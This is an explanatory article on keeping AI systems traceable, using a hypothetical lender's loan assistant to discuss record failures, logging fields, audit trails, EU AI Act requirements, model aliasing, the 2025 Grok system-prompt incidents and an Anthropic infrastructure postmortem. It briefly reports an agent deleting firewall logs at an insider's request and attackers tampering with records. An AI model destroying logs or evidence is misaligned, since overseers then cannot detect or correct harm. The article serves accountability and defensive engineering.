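# Keeping AI Systems Traceable When Things Fail, and How Traceability Supports Accountability

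## What traceability means and why losing it is a distinct safety problem

Traceability is the ability to establish afterwards what a system did, from what inputs and components, and under whose decisions. The idea is older than modern AI, and *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) collects definitions that engineers already used. The standards bodies ISO, IEC and IEEE define traceability as the degree to which people can establish relationships between requirements, system elements, tests and tasks. The definition from NIST, the US standards institute, requires that people can trace a security-relevant action to the party on whose behalf it happened. An AI system loses traceability when a record that somebody later needs never existed, has vanished or no longer makes sense.

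A hypothetical lender uses an AI assistant to handle 50,000 loan applications a day. The assistant makes five model calls for each application, so it should leave 250,000 records a day. At 8 kilobytes each, these records total 2 gigabytes a day and arrive at an average of 2.9 a second, with a peak of 29. In March the assistant refuses a loan to a woman who earns well above the lender's threshold, and in June she complains. To investigate, the lender needs to know whether the assistant read her income or a figure from a stranger's payslip, which version of the model produced the refusal, and whether anyone had edited its instructions that week. The lender also needs to know whether a member of staff approved the letter or it went out automatically, and, if it was automatic, who had decided to allow that.

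Without records, nobody at the lender can answer, because nobody was watching. The model keeps no memory of a call after it ends, so asking the assistant doesn't help. Any explanation it gives in June is a guess about what happened in March.

The *model* is the trained program that turns an input into an output. The *prompt* is the whole input to one model call, which in the lender's case consists of its standing instructions, the applicant's documents and the question. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser, a database or a command line. The lender's assistant is an agent if it looks up credit files by itself. A *record* is a stored entry about one event, such as a model call or a human approval, and a *log* is a time-ordered collection of records that a system writes automatically. An *audit trail* combines logs with records of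 human decisions and is kept so that an outsider can check it. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from data, which changes if the data change. If the lender stores a hash of its instructions with each decision, an investigator can later check whether an archived file is the one the assistant used.

Traceability differs from explainability, transparency and reproducibility, though people often use the word loosely for all three. The March refusal illustrates the differences. Explainability concerns why a model turned a given input into a given output. An explanation tool might correctly identify a low income figure as the reason for the refusal, even though nobody can establish whose income it was. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and use. The lender could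 publish all of that and still not know which model version handled this application. Reproducibility means that the same inputs and settings give the same output. If the lender runs the application again in June and the assistant approves it, the lender learns how the assistant behaves in June but not what happened in March. A good record makes the March refusal traceable even if the model never refuses the applicant again.

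The terminology is not settled. Verma and colleagues prefer "auditability", meaning that a system can be evaluated systematically and independently against set standards. They say this requires, among other things, traceable data and access to logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the same word for something much closer to traceability, namely that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions while it runs and afterwards.

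### Kroll's wider account

Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) examines how AI principles and policy documents from around the world use the term "traceability" and derives a set of requirements on software from them. On Kroll's account, traceability means establishing how a system worked, how people created it, and for what purpose, in a way that explains why the system behaves as it does. This requires more than a log of what the software did, which is what many engineers mean by the term, because the records also have to connect the system to the human decisions behind it.

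Kroll gave his reasons more clearly in an earlier paper, *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018). He argued that no system is wholly inscrutable, because the people who deployed it must have judged it fit for some use, and outsiders can examine that judgement. He was wary of explanations of single outputs, which can be "just-so" stories that make a wrong picture more believable. In one of his examples, a credit model could well learn that the quality of a borrower's clothes correlates with income, and so with creditworthiness. A proper review should reject such a model, because nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy.

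If the lender's assistant did this, a perfect log of the March calls would contain the description of the woman's clothes and the refusal that followed. It would omit the meeting a year earlier at which somebody decided that photographs were an acceptable input, or at which nobody raised the question. The lender would have full traceability under a narrow definition but a serious gap under Kroll's. Kroll's definition seems better, since an investigator with only the log would find only the symptom. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) draws on similar thinking about audits, in which records of who approved a deployment, and which risks they assessed or waived, count as evidence in their own right.

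Even Kroll's version of traceability has a limit, since a lender can perfectly trace a reckless decision. *Provenance* is the recorded origin and history of data, a model or an output, while traceability concerns how things relate. Azarang uses a separate term, justifiability, for whether the evidence available at the time warranted releasing the system. Only a check of justifiability can conclude that it did not.

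### Five kinds of failure

A traceability failure is any event or design fault that makes an output impossible to trace. Sorting these failures by what went wrong with the record is useful because the remedies differ.

Sometimes the record never existed, because the designers didn't think to create one or the action happened where nothing was logged. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn, in joint guidance on agents, that tools may operate outside the boundary that a system monitors. People also create this gap. An interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described colleagues who copied AI-generated text into their work without marking where it came from.

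A system can also try to make a record and fail. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) reports a simulation of 500 robot decision cycles in which 5 audit records, or 1.0%, were lost because writing them timed out under heavy load. The experimenters built failures into the simulation, so the figure is better evidence of how records can be lost than of how often real robots lose them. For the lender, a 1% loss would mean 2,500 records a day. If losses were independent, the chance that an application kept all five of its records would be 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, and roughly 2,450 applications a day would be missing at least one. Losses that came in bursts would affect fewer applications but remove more records from each. The result is also a reason for caution about *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design whose evidence records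 are supposed to be complete by construction, because the simulated robots were also meant to leave a structured record of every decision.

Alteration is different because the record survives but is wrong, or someone removed it on purpose. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats from a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, includes a scenario in which an attacker manipulates the records of an AI-driven financial system so that unauthorised transactions are recorded only partly or not at all. Engineers call a log *tamper-evident* if people can detect later changes or deletions, even if they couldn't prevent them.

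Records can also survive intact but be impossible to link to each other or to the output in question. In the robot simulation, this was slightly more common than outright loss. Of the 500 cycles, 7 (1.4%) lacked a complete chain of evidence, for instance because a link between a decision and the sensor data behind it had become corrupt. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives an office example, in which a tool history may prove that an agent sent a message but not record which user's request authorised the recipient or which policy permitted the sending. Labels are a common cause. If the lender's records name the model as "production", and staff later put a new model behind that name, every old record now points to the wrong model. A hash of the model and its settings would avoid this problem, but Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 software delivery platforms and found none that by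 default records a hash of the full configuration, meaning the model version, instructions, tools and other settings together.

Finally, a record can be complete and correctly linked but still make no sense to the person who needs it. According to the agencies' guidance, agents produce long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context, often repetitive and loosely structured, from which people struggle to extract anything useful. Such a log may still be good enough for developers. *When Agents Act Unwatched* found that several of the systems it examined provided detailed technical traces but no equivalent for the person whose work, account or transaction had changed. Storing more doesn't solve this problem, and large logs also expose private data to people who don't need it.

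Real incidents may well mix these. The *Five-Plane* paper describes a security team that tries to reconstruct what an agent did and finds logs that are unstructured, incomplete and scattered across streams, with no guarantee that they are unaltered.

### Whether the problem is a separate one

The case for treating the loss of traceability as a safety problem, distinct from the errors the records would have documented, has four parts, some stronger than others.

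Someone who receives a wrong decision may object to it, but when the assistant fails to write a record, applicants still get their letters on time and no alarm sounds. Azarang reports a case from a software pipeline with a blocking safety gate and a suite of evaluations. The pipeline authorised a release although the field identifying what the evaluations had tested was empty in all fourteen evidence records, and the one remaining identifier was the same for two different releases. The pipeline's own checks missed the fault, but an outside tool found it and the team repaired it within the week. A single case proves only that this can happen. Because all fourteen records were present, counting them would not have revealed the problem. A lender that counted its records every night, expecting 250,000, would notice a lost batch but not an empty field.

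The event that does the harm can also destroy the evidence of it. Suppose the assistant holds its records in memory and writes them to disk every ten seconds. At peak, a crash wipes out as many as 290 records, very likely including the request that caused it. The lender could keep 99.9% of its records over a year and still lose most of the ones an investigator would ask for. Preventing this loss requires designing the system to keep *durable* records, which survive a crash or power cut straight after the system writes them. Deliberate harm can destroy evidence too. In a scenario from the agencies' guidance, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch on every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has the permissions, so it does both. The agencies therefore advise operators to hold any request to delete logs until a human has reviewed and approved it.

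A lost record usually cannot be recovered. The lender can patch a faulty assistant next week, but by then it cannot reconstruct what an unrecorded prompt contained in March. *Replay*, running the same model again on the recorded inputs and settings, requires the inputs that are missing. It is also an unreliable substitute for a record, since the agencies point out that agents may act differently on prompts that look identical, because of randomness in the model, differences in context or changes in their surroundings. Some evidence may survive elsewhere. The *provider*, the company that supplies the model, may have kept its own copy of the call, and the *deployer*, here the lender, may find the refusal letter in its outgoing mail. In the robot simulation, most of the chain normally survived even where it was no longer complete.

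Finally, the cause stays unknown and the harm can recur. If a fault misreads one application in a thousand, it affects 50 people a day, or about 4,500 in the ninety days between the refusal and the complaint. Without records, the lender can't tell whether the woman's case was isolated or one of thousands. In *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, includes acting to get a better outcome next time as part of accountability after a bad one, but that is hard for the lender to do when nobody has found the cause.

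However, this step has the least evidence behind it. Kroll (2018) points out that people can often understand an opaque system through careful experiments and new data. The lender could feed its assistant a few thousand test applications and perhaps catch the misreading, or it could just go back to last month's version. But testing can't identify the 4,500 people and put their cases right.

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that traceability is just a documentation duty, that transparency already covers it, and that it doesn't need to be a separate principle. This view has respectable support. The engineering association IEEE, in the *Transparency* chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design*, treats traceability as one of several concepts that transparency addresses, alongside explainability and interpretability. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* merges traceability with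 comprehensibility because both depend on an organisation's ability to know what the system does and explain it. Verma and colleagues list missing logs together with poor documentation among the organisational obstacles to auditing AI.

Losing traceability is partly a transparency problem. Where nobody made a record, or outsiders can't understand it, better documentation habits are much of the answer. But a duty of transparency covers only information that exists, and a timeout, crash or attacker can destroy information before anyone can disclose it. Staff can write an overdue description of the model in June, but they can't recover the contents of a March call that the system didn't save at the time. A lender that publishes nothing can also be fully traceable if it keeps complete, secure records for authorised investigators.

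Losing a record causes harm indirectly, because people can then no longer detect, correct or contest errors such as a wrongly refused loan. Traceability failure is therefore a distinct engineering problem but not a distinct source of harm. Security specialists have moved towards this view. OWASP lists "Repudiation & Untraceability" as one of seventeen threats to agents, and the five countries' agencies make "accountability risks" one of five risk categories, alongside privileges, design, behaviour and structure. The *Five-Plane* paper explicitly describes its equivalent threat as a failure to account for actions, not an action of the agent.

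### Where three frameworks file it

General AI frameworks place the problem less clearly. The 2017 Asilomar principles, published as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles*, include one called Failure Transparency: "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." It is listed under "Ethics and Values", straight after a separate principle on safety. It applies only once harm has occurred, but complying with it requires records made beforehand. On the day in March, the lender doesn't know which of its 50,000 applications will turn out to matter, so it has to record all of them. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, called this principle and the neighbouring one on judicial decisions "much too narrow". The transparency he proposed in his title is roughly what Kroll later put into his definition.

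greentfrapp's *OECD's Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a summary of the original text, lists traceability under "Robustness, security and safety". In May 2024, a revision of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) moved it to the accountability principle, "as the most appropriate principle", and the robustness principle no longer mentions it. The move makes sense because it ties records to the people who must answer for the system. They should ensure traceability of datasets, processes and decisions so that others can analyse outputs and get responses to inquiries. But the move left a gap, because the robustness principle requires systems to function appropriately in "adverse conditions", while the accountability principle has no such requirement for the records.

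IBM's catalogue of AI risks takes a third approach, sorting each risk by where it originates (inputs, inference, outputs or non-technical matters) and then by a dimension such as fairness or explainability (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, *AI Risk Atlas*, 2025). Explainability includes both "Untraceable attribution", in IBM's *AI risk atlas* (2025), and the later entry on agents, IBM's *Unexplainable and untraceable actions risk for AI* (2025). The later entry warns that trace information for an agent's actions may be imprecise, or difficult or impossible to obtain. A separate IBM guide lists traceability and reproducibility as new challenges that come with agents, yet counts untraceable actions as a known risk that agents intensify, so IBM's classification isn't quite consistent.

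The atlas's robustness entries cover poisoned training data, attacks on the model or its prompts, and hallucination. A lender that tested its assistant against those entries would try to trick it with malicious prompts and check its answers for invented facts. The entries would not lead the lender to shut down its log server and check which records survived.

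## Deciding what to record

The lender has to decide what to record before it can protect its records. It can do this better by listing the questions somebody will ask after a complaint, then choosing the fields needed to answer them, than by keeping whatever its software already emits. Engineers tend to set up that output to find bugs.

The lender might begin by listing who could ask about a decision, such as a refused applicant, an auditor, a regulator or its own security team. It then writes down their questions in a form that has a factual answer, such as "Which income figure did the assistant read, and from which document?" rather than "Was the refusal fair?" For each question, the team names the field that would hold the answer and finds out when the value exists. A content filter's verdict may exist only for a few milliseconds during the call, so the software has to record it then.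 A manager's approval may exist only in an email, so somebody has to enter it. Finally, the team checks whether each field would still make sense after the lender has replaced the model, edited the instructions and reorganised its document store. An entry such as "production" or "current policy" wouldn't, because it doesn't identify the version in use at the time. The team can drop any field that doesn't help answer a question, since it takes up space and may expose someone's data.

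ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging (ISO/IEC 24970), takes a similar approach but starts from risk. Organisations must consider risk when they decide which events to detect, which of those are relevant, and which of the relevant events to log. They must also explain and justify their criteria in the technical documentation. According to the draft, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. The lender should therefore expect to add fields when a complaint raises a question its records can't answer. It can't fill in new fields for past cases, so it should start with too many rather than too few.

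### The fields for one model call

Every record needs a time. The ISO/IEC draft recommends timestamps precise enough for the type of event, a way to determine the time zone, and records in the same order as the events where this is feasible. The lender writes 29 records a second at its peak, and timestamps to the nearest second wouldn't show their order, so it needs milliseconds or a running number. A case identifier links the five calls for one application, so investigators don't have to match them by name and time. The user field names the person or service that started the call. If an overnight job started it, the field should name the job, and somebody should be able to look up who runs it.

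Teams are most likely to cut the input short, because it is the longest field. The record should hold the full text the model received, including the filled-in template and any retrieved documents. A template's name and a customer number aren't enough, because the documents behind them can change. The record also needs each retrieved document's identifier, its version and the case it belongs to. An 8-kilobyte record has room for the text extracted from a payslip but not for a scan of the page. If the lender stores only the text, an investigator can see that the assistant worked with a monthly income of 1,140 but can't tell whether the payslip gave that figure or the scanning software misread it. Recording a hash of the scan and a pointer to the stored file solves this, if the lender keeps the file.

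The record then identifies the exact model and the version of the instructions. This is harder than it sounds and needs separate treatment. The record also includes settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and the maximum output length, which can cut an answer off before its last condition. The output field should contain what the model produced before other software reformatted it. If the applicant received something different, the lender needs both versions.

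Filter results should include passes as well as blocks. Otherwise, a blank could mean either that the filter found nothing wrong or that it never ran. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft European logging standard prEN 18229-1, defines "event" to include an expected change that does not occur. Under this definition, the lender can record a missed human review as an event.

Records of human action should include who acted, when they opened the case, when they decided, and both the draft and the final text, because a ticked "approved" box shows little on its own. A clerk who approved a refusal four seconds after opening it probably didn't read the payslip. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes a scenario in which an AI assistant writes up doctors' visit notes, and months later a safety team finds delays in following up abnormal test results.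 The team needs to know how often doctors accepted the assistant's text with minimal edits, which it can't work out without comparing the drafts with the final notes.

### What agents add

An agent acts between model calls, so its records must also include the parameters and result of each tool call. Suppose the assistant looks up a credit file with the right name but the wrong date of birth, and the result shows a bad credit history. Only the parameters would show that the history belongs to someone else. Guidance in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists outcomes separately from outputs. The distinction is useful because an email tool can return "sent" for a letter that never arrives.

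The record should also identify the permission the agent acted under. An agent that uses an employee's login leaves records that look like the employee's own work. Bengio and colleagues describe a proposal by the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, to replace this practice with explicit delegation, in which the agent identifies itself as an agent and proves whom it is acting for and what it may do. A lender whose system works this way can copy all three facts into the record.

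Agents can also hand parts of a task to other agents, some of which exist only briefly. Each record therefore needs to identify both its task and the parent task that created that task. The case identifier groups all the records for one application, while the parent links show who delegated what to whom. An investigator who starts from the refusal letter can follow these links back to the original request. If a link is missing, the records below it remain in the log, but nobody can tell who ordered the work they describe.

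Bengio and colleagues also want developers to record reasoning traces, including how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. These traces may help an investigator decide where to look, but they may not accurately describe how the model reached its output.

### Approvals and waivers

All of these fields describe what happened while the system was running. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Victor Ojewale, Harini Suresh and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) proposes a record of the system's whole life, from the choice of training data to the response to incidents. Software records technical events, such as the end of a test, a deployment or a change of settings. People add three other types of record to the same trail. An *approval* authorises something, such as a dataset or a wider release. A *risk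 waiver* permits a departure from the normal controls, with a limit on its duration or scope. An *attestation* is a statement that something is true, for instance that the evaluation was complete. Each of these three records includes the name of the person who decided, the reason, the systems covered, any conditions and the supporting documents.

In the paper's other scenario, a bank's chatbot answers mortgage questions. A customer follows its advice, and the bank's underwriters later tell him that the recommended mortgage doesn't suit his income and risk profile. A transcript would show the advice, but the bank also needs to know which version of the chatbot was serving that channel, which instructions and settings were active, which customers had access, whether anyone had applied an emergency fix, and who had authorised it. According to Ojewale and colleagues, many organisations would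 have to piece this together from experiment trackers, software delivery logs, configuration files and email threads.

All records in the proposed trail share twelve core fields, including the time, the actor, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. An investigator can filter by deployment and read the history in order. An organisation can also require an approval covering each deployment before it finishes, so that a missing approval shows up as a gap in the sequence. If someone changed the bank's instructions late one evening without permission, the trail would contain the change without a matching approval, and nobody would have to rely on memory to find it.

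Both scenarios are invented and the software is a small proof of concept, so the paper shows that such a trail is feasible but not that investigators do better with one. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail records the order of events but doesn't prove that one caused another. The bank would still have to interview staff to learn why this customer got bad advice.

The software's live-request monitor stores only hashes of each request and response, the response time and, optionally, a short preview. These records would have shown that a call took place in March, but not which payslip the assistant read. The lender therefore needs full records of its calls as well as the lifecycle trail.

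### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires logging for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, such a system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or in which someone has substantially modified it. They must also support the provider's monitoring of the system after it goes on sale and let deployers monitor it in operation.

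The article doesn't specify which fields to log for most systems, as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) points out. This lets a credit assistant and a medical scanner log different things, but providers have to guess what a regulator will find sufficient. Records of individual calls are a good start. The appliedAI Institute's *record keeping*, a guide for engineers, explains that they can serve all three purposes by helping to identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, detect gradual changes in the data and monitor daily operation.

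Only remote biometric identification has a list of minimum fields. Such systems identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The logs must include:

- the start and end date and time of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data for which the search led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

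These fields suit an inquiry into a false match. They don't require the system to keep images of people it failed to match, which protects passers-by but makes it hard to investigate why the system missed somebody. The list also omits the software version and the similarity score required for a match, so a provider that wanted to explain a false match would have to record both under the general purposes.

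None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules from their original general date of 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products. Credit scoring is an Annex III use, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, so the earlier date would apply to the lender if it operated in the EU.

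### Two standards in progress

Standards bodies are writing two documents to fill in the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical specification, and prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to the Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

Under the ISO/IEC draft, a record can contain a timestamp, a source, an event-type code, the content and a severity level. The draft groups the triggers for logging into ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. The documentation must specify what the system does when logging fails, for instance because the log's memory is full.

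*EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, suggests that the draft mostly requires information about errors. It lists error codes, messages, severity, retries, fallbacks and escalation, along with timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. No component reported an error when the assistant refused the woman's loan, so a log of errors would have missed it. But the draft's triggers for recording also include a user's request and its outcome, so the lender has a reason to record ordinary calls.

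The European draft also defines traceability for Article 12. The logs must let a regulator or provider verify that the system worked in line with the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. The woman needs more than this, because the lender could prove that it ran the right version for the right purpose and still not know whose payslip the assistant had read.

The draft also makes the degree of traceability depend on the possible harm. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the provider must keep logs until people can identify and attribute it. The provider must also continually reassess which events to log.

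Neither document was final in June 2026. Smith reported then that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out for enquiry, the stage at which national members comment. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards institute, already gives the international standard a 2026 date. CEN's schedule puts publication of the European standard at 30 May 2027. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. If the European standard skips that vote, any comments would have to wait for the next version.

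The status matters because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, but only once the European Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. The first AI Act standard to reach that stage covers quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), and gives no such presumption for logging. The lender can use the two drafts as checklists for now, but following them doesn't yet give it any legal protection.

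### Who has to do the work

The Singapore Consensus guidance on auditability divides the work between companies. Agent developers build the logging, including fields for inputs, tool calls and outcomes, and an interface where users can inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers configure the logging for their setting, protect the logs, make them tamper-evident, and monitor them for signs of trouble. When several agents work together, whoever operates the software that assigns their tasks (the orchestration layer) has to keep the audit trail coherent across agents and organisations.

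This division makes sense because a developer can't know that a lender needs application numbers in every record. But the lender can't switch on a field that the developer never built, so it should check the available fields before it buys an agent. If the lender builds its own assistant on somebody else's model, it does both jobs. Help Net Security argues that the lender would then also take on the provider's duties under the AI Act, because the high-risk rules apply to the finished system and not to the model.

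Bengio and colleagues see regulators converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. That goal is sensible, but it goes further than Article 12, which requires automatic recording and doesn't mention tampering.

### Recording everything or only some of it

Full capture means saving every field of every call. For the lender, this comes to 730 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk, so storage is a poor reason to save less. At the same record size, a service with a billion calls a day would write 8 terabytes a day, and storage costs would matter more. The ISO/IEC draft also warns that logging can slow a system down.

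Privacy is a stronger objection to full logging. A full log contains every applicant's income, debts and documents, which makes it an attractive target for thieves. Bengio and colleagues note that Google's approach to agent security includes protecting the logs themselves for this reason. Ojewale and colleagues advise teams to favor metadata, such as times and identifiers, over raw text. How long the lender may keep the text is a further legal question.

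Selective capture can easily miss the case that turns out to matter. If the lender saved a random tenth of its calls, the chance of keeping all five calls for a given application would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. With 50,000 applications a day, it would get one complete case every two days on average. Saving every call for a random tenth of applications would give it 5,000 complete cases a day, enough to spot general trends, but would still have a 90% chance of missing the woman's case. Saving only refusals would capture her case, but it would miss people whom the same fault had wrongly approved and leave investigators with no ordinary approvals for comparison.

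Replacing the text with hashes avoids exposing it, but a hash can't bring back a document that nobody kept.

For loan decisions, the case for full capture is stronger. The lender can reduce the privacy risk by splitting each record in two, as Ojewale and colleagues suggest for live monitoring. Most staff would see only a thin record with times, identifiers, hashes and a pointer to the full text. The full text would sit in a separate store with stricter access, where the lender would log every visit. The lender can also save its standing instructions once per version instead of copying them into every record. If those instructions made up 5 of each record's 8 kilobytes, the daily volume would fall from 2 gigabytes to 0.75. Selective capture remains reasonable for low-stakes uses, such as a chatbot that gives out branch opening hours.

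### A complete record

The record below covers the call that produced the March refusal and the tool call that supplied its payslip. All values are invented. The woman's application number is 31-7702. Every component worked and every filter passed, but the assistant fetched a payslip from application 31-7720, so it assessed her on someone else's income.

Asterisks mark fields that tools often omit by default. Defaults vary between products, so the lender should check its own tools. Help Net Security reports that standard application logging easily captures tool calls, delegation, model responses and final answers. Ojewale and colleagues found that development tools often leave out who approved a change, on what conditions and why. The asterisk on the configuration hash is based on Azarang's survey of delivery platforms, and those on the permission and the authorising request are based on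 gaps that *When Agents Act Unwatched* describes.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 March, 10:42:07.318 UTC |
| Case and call | Application 31-7702, call 4 of 5 |
| Started by | Online application service |
| Task and parent task | T4 "decide application", created by T1 "process application" |
| Model version | Provider's model, build 2.3.1 |
| Instructions version | 47 |
| Hash of full configuration* | 9f3c…71a1 |
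| Settings | Temperature 0, maximum output 800 words |
| Full input | Pointer to the exact text in the restricted store, with its hash |
| Tool call and parameters | Fetch document: type "payslip", application 31-7720 |
| Tool result | Payslip D-5518, version 1, from application 31-7720, monthly income 1,140, with a hash of the scan |
| Permission used* | Read access to all applicants' documents |
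| Request that authorised the action* | Applicant's submission of application 31-7702 |
| Output | "Refuse: income below threshold" |
| Filter results | Personal-data filter, version 3: pass. Discrimination filter, version 5: pass |
| Human action | No review. The system sent the letter at 10:42:31 |
| Approval for sending without review* | Head of lending, 4 February |
| Reason for the approval* | "Refusals on income alone follow a fixed rule" |
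| Conditions of the approval* | Loans under 10,000 only, expires 30 June |

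## Tying an output to its exact model, data and settings, and running it again

The record of the March refusal lists the model as "build 2.3.1" and the instructions as "version 47". An investigator in June can use these entries only if someone can still look up what they referred to in March. A hash is more reliable than a version number because it changes automatically when the contents change, while a version number changes only if someone remembers to update it.

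The lender can combine its hashes in a manifest, a short file that lists the model, instructions, settings, filters, each tool's code and the software that runs the model. It then hashes the manifest and stores the result with every call as the "hash of full configuration". A new hash shows that something changed but not what, so the lender also has to keep every manifest and the components it lists.

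Retrieved documents vary from call to call, so their hashes go in each call's own record. The lender saves each document under its hash in a store that never overwrites files. If 10,000 calls retrieve the same page of lending rules, the store holds one copy. If someone revises the page in April, the store still has the March text. If the record held only a link, an investigator reviewing a March call in June would read the April rules and might conclude that the assistant had ignored them. Saving the search query isn't enough either, because the same query can return a different page after the search index changes.

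### Model names that change their meaning

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, set during training. A lender that runs a model on its own servers can hash the weight files, and a swapped or damaged file will then give a different hash. A lender that sends requests to a provider over the internet never sees the files, so it has only the model's name to identify it by.

Some model names are aliases, which the provider can point at a new model. Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* described aliases that moved to each new stable version as soon as Google released it, without any change to the customer's code. Other names always refer to the same model. According to AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026), Anthropic documents its pinned Claude names as frozen snapshots, while OpenAI's Sol, Terra and Luna names stand for levels of capability, and the model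 behind each can change.

Even a model name with a version number may not identify the model that produced an output. On 8 October 2026 Google announced that requests for gemini-3.7-flash now go automatically to gemini-3.8-flash. A lender that requested the older model in November and logged only that name would have recorded the wrong model all month. From 1 December, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), Google also sends requests for gemini-2.5-flash to gemini-3.5-flash-lite. The lender should therefore log both the model name it requested and any model name returned with the response.

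Google Cloud's business platform, Vertex AI, typically returns an error when a customer requests a retired model. This is better for traceability because the error can't put a false model name in the records, though it may stop the lender's applications for an afternoon.

### The instructions behind Grok

Changing a model's instructions can alter its behaviour as much as replacing the model. Elon Musk's company xAI blamed three public failures of its chatbot Grok in 2025 on Grok's *system prompt*, the standing instructions sent with every request.

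In February 2025, Grok briefly censored sources that described Musk and President Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025).

In May, Grok began answering unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to a company statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone made an unauthorised change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and circumvented xAI's review process. xAI promised extra checks, a 24-hour monitoring team and publication of Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The statement did not include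 the wording of the change or the name of the person who made it. When users asked, Grok blamed a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's account of who edited its instructions cannot replace a record of the change.

The July failure, in which Grok praised Hitler, had a different cause. xAI said that an update to upstream code had pulled in deprecated instructions, and that the update was live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the team found the responsible lines through ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changed. One of those lines told Grok to reply to a post "just like a human". xAI could run these tests because it still had both the deprecated instructions and the model.

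Outsiders couldn't have done the same from the published prompts. In his blog post *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that one of the lines xAI blamed wasn't in the history of those prompts, which the company updated by hand. This was two months after the promise in May. The omission fits xAI's explanation, since text added by code may never appear in the file that people review and publish.

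The lender has the same weakness if it hashes only the file called "version 47". Its software could add an old paragraph to the instructions before sending them to the model, and the file's hash would still match. The lender therefore also needs to hash the final text, immediately before it calls the model.

### The route a request takes

A request can also go wrong when the model's name, weights and instructions are all correct. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September of that year in the systems that run its Claude models. Anthropic runs these models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Customers also reach them through Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

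| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | New routing from 4 September, complete on all platforms by 18 September |
| Stray characters in the output | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Rollback on 2 September |
| The likeliest next word sometimes vanished | 25 or 26 August (the post gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rollbacks on 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3), and later on Sonnet 4 as a precaution |

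The routing fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming version with a much longer input limit. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. This figure is higher because each user sends many messages. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their later requests would probably go there too. On Bedrock the share of requests affected peaked at 0.18%, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. Two customers using the same model on the same day could therefore face very different risks, depending on where they had bought it.

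Anthropic did not report such shares for the other two faults. The stray characters came from a speed optimisation that occasionally gave a high probability to text that rarely belongs, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

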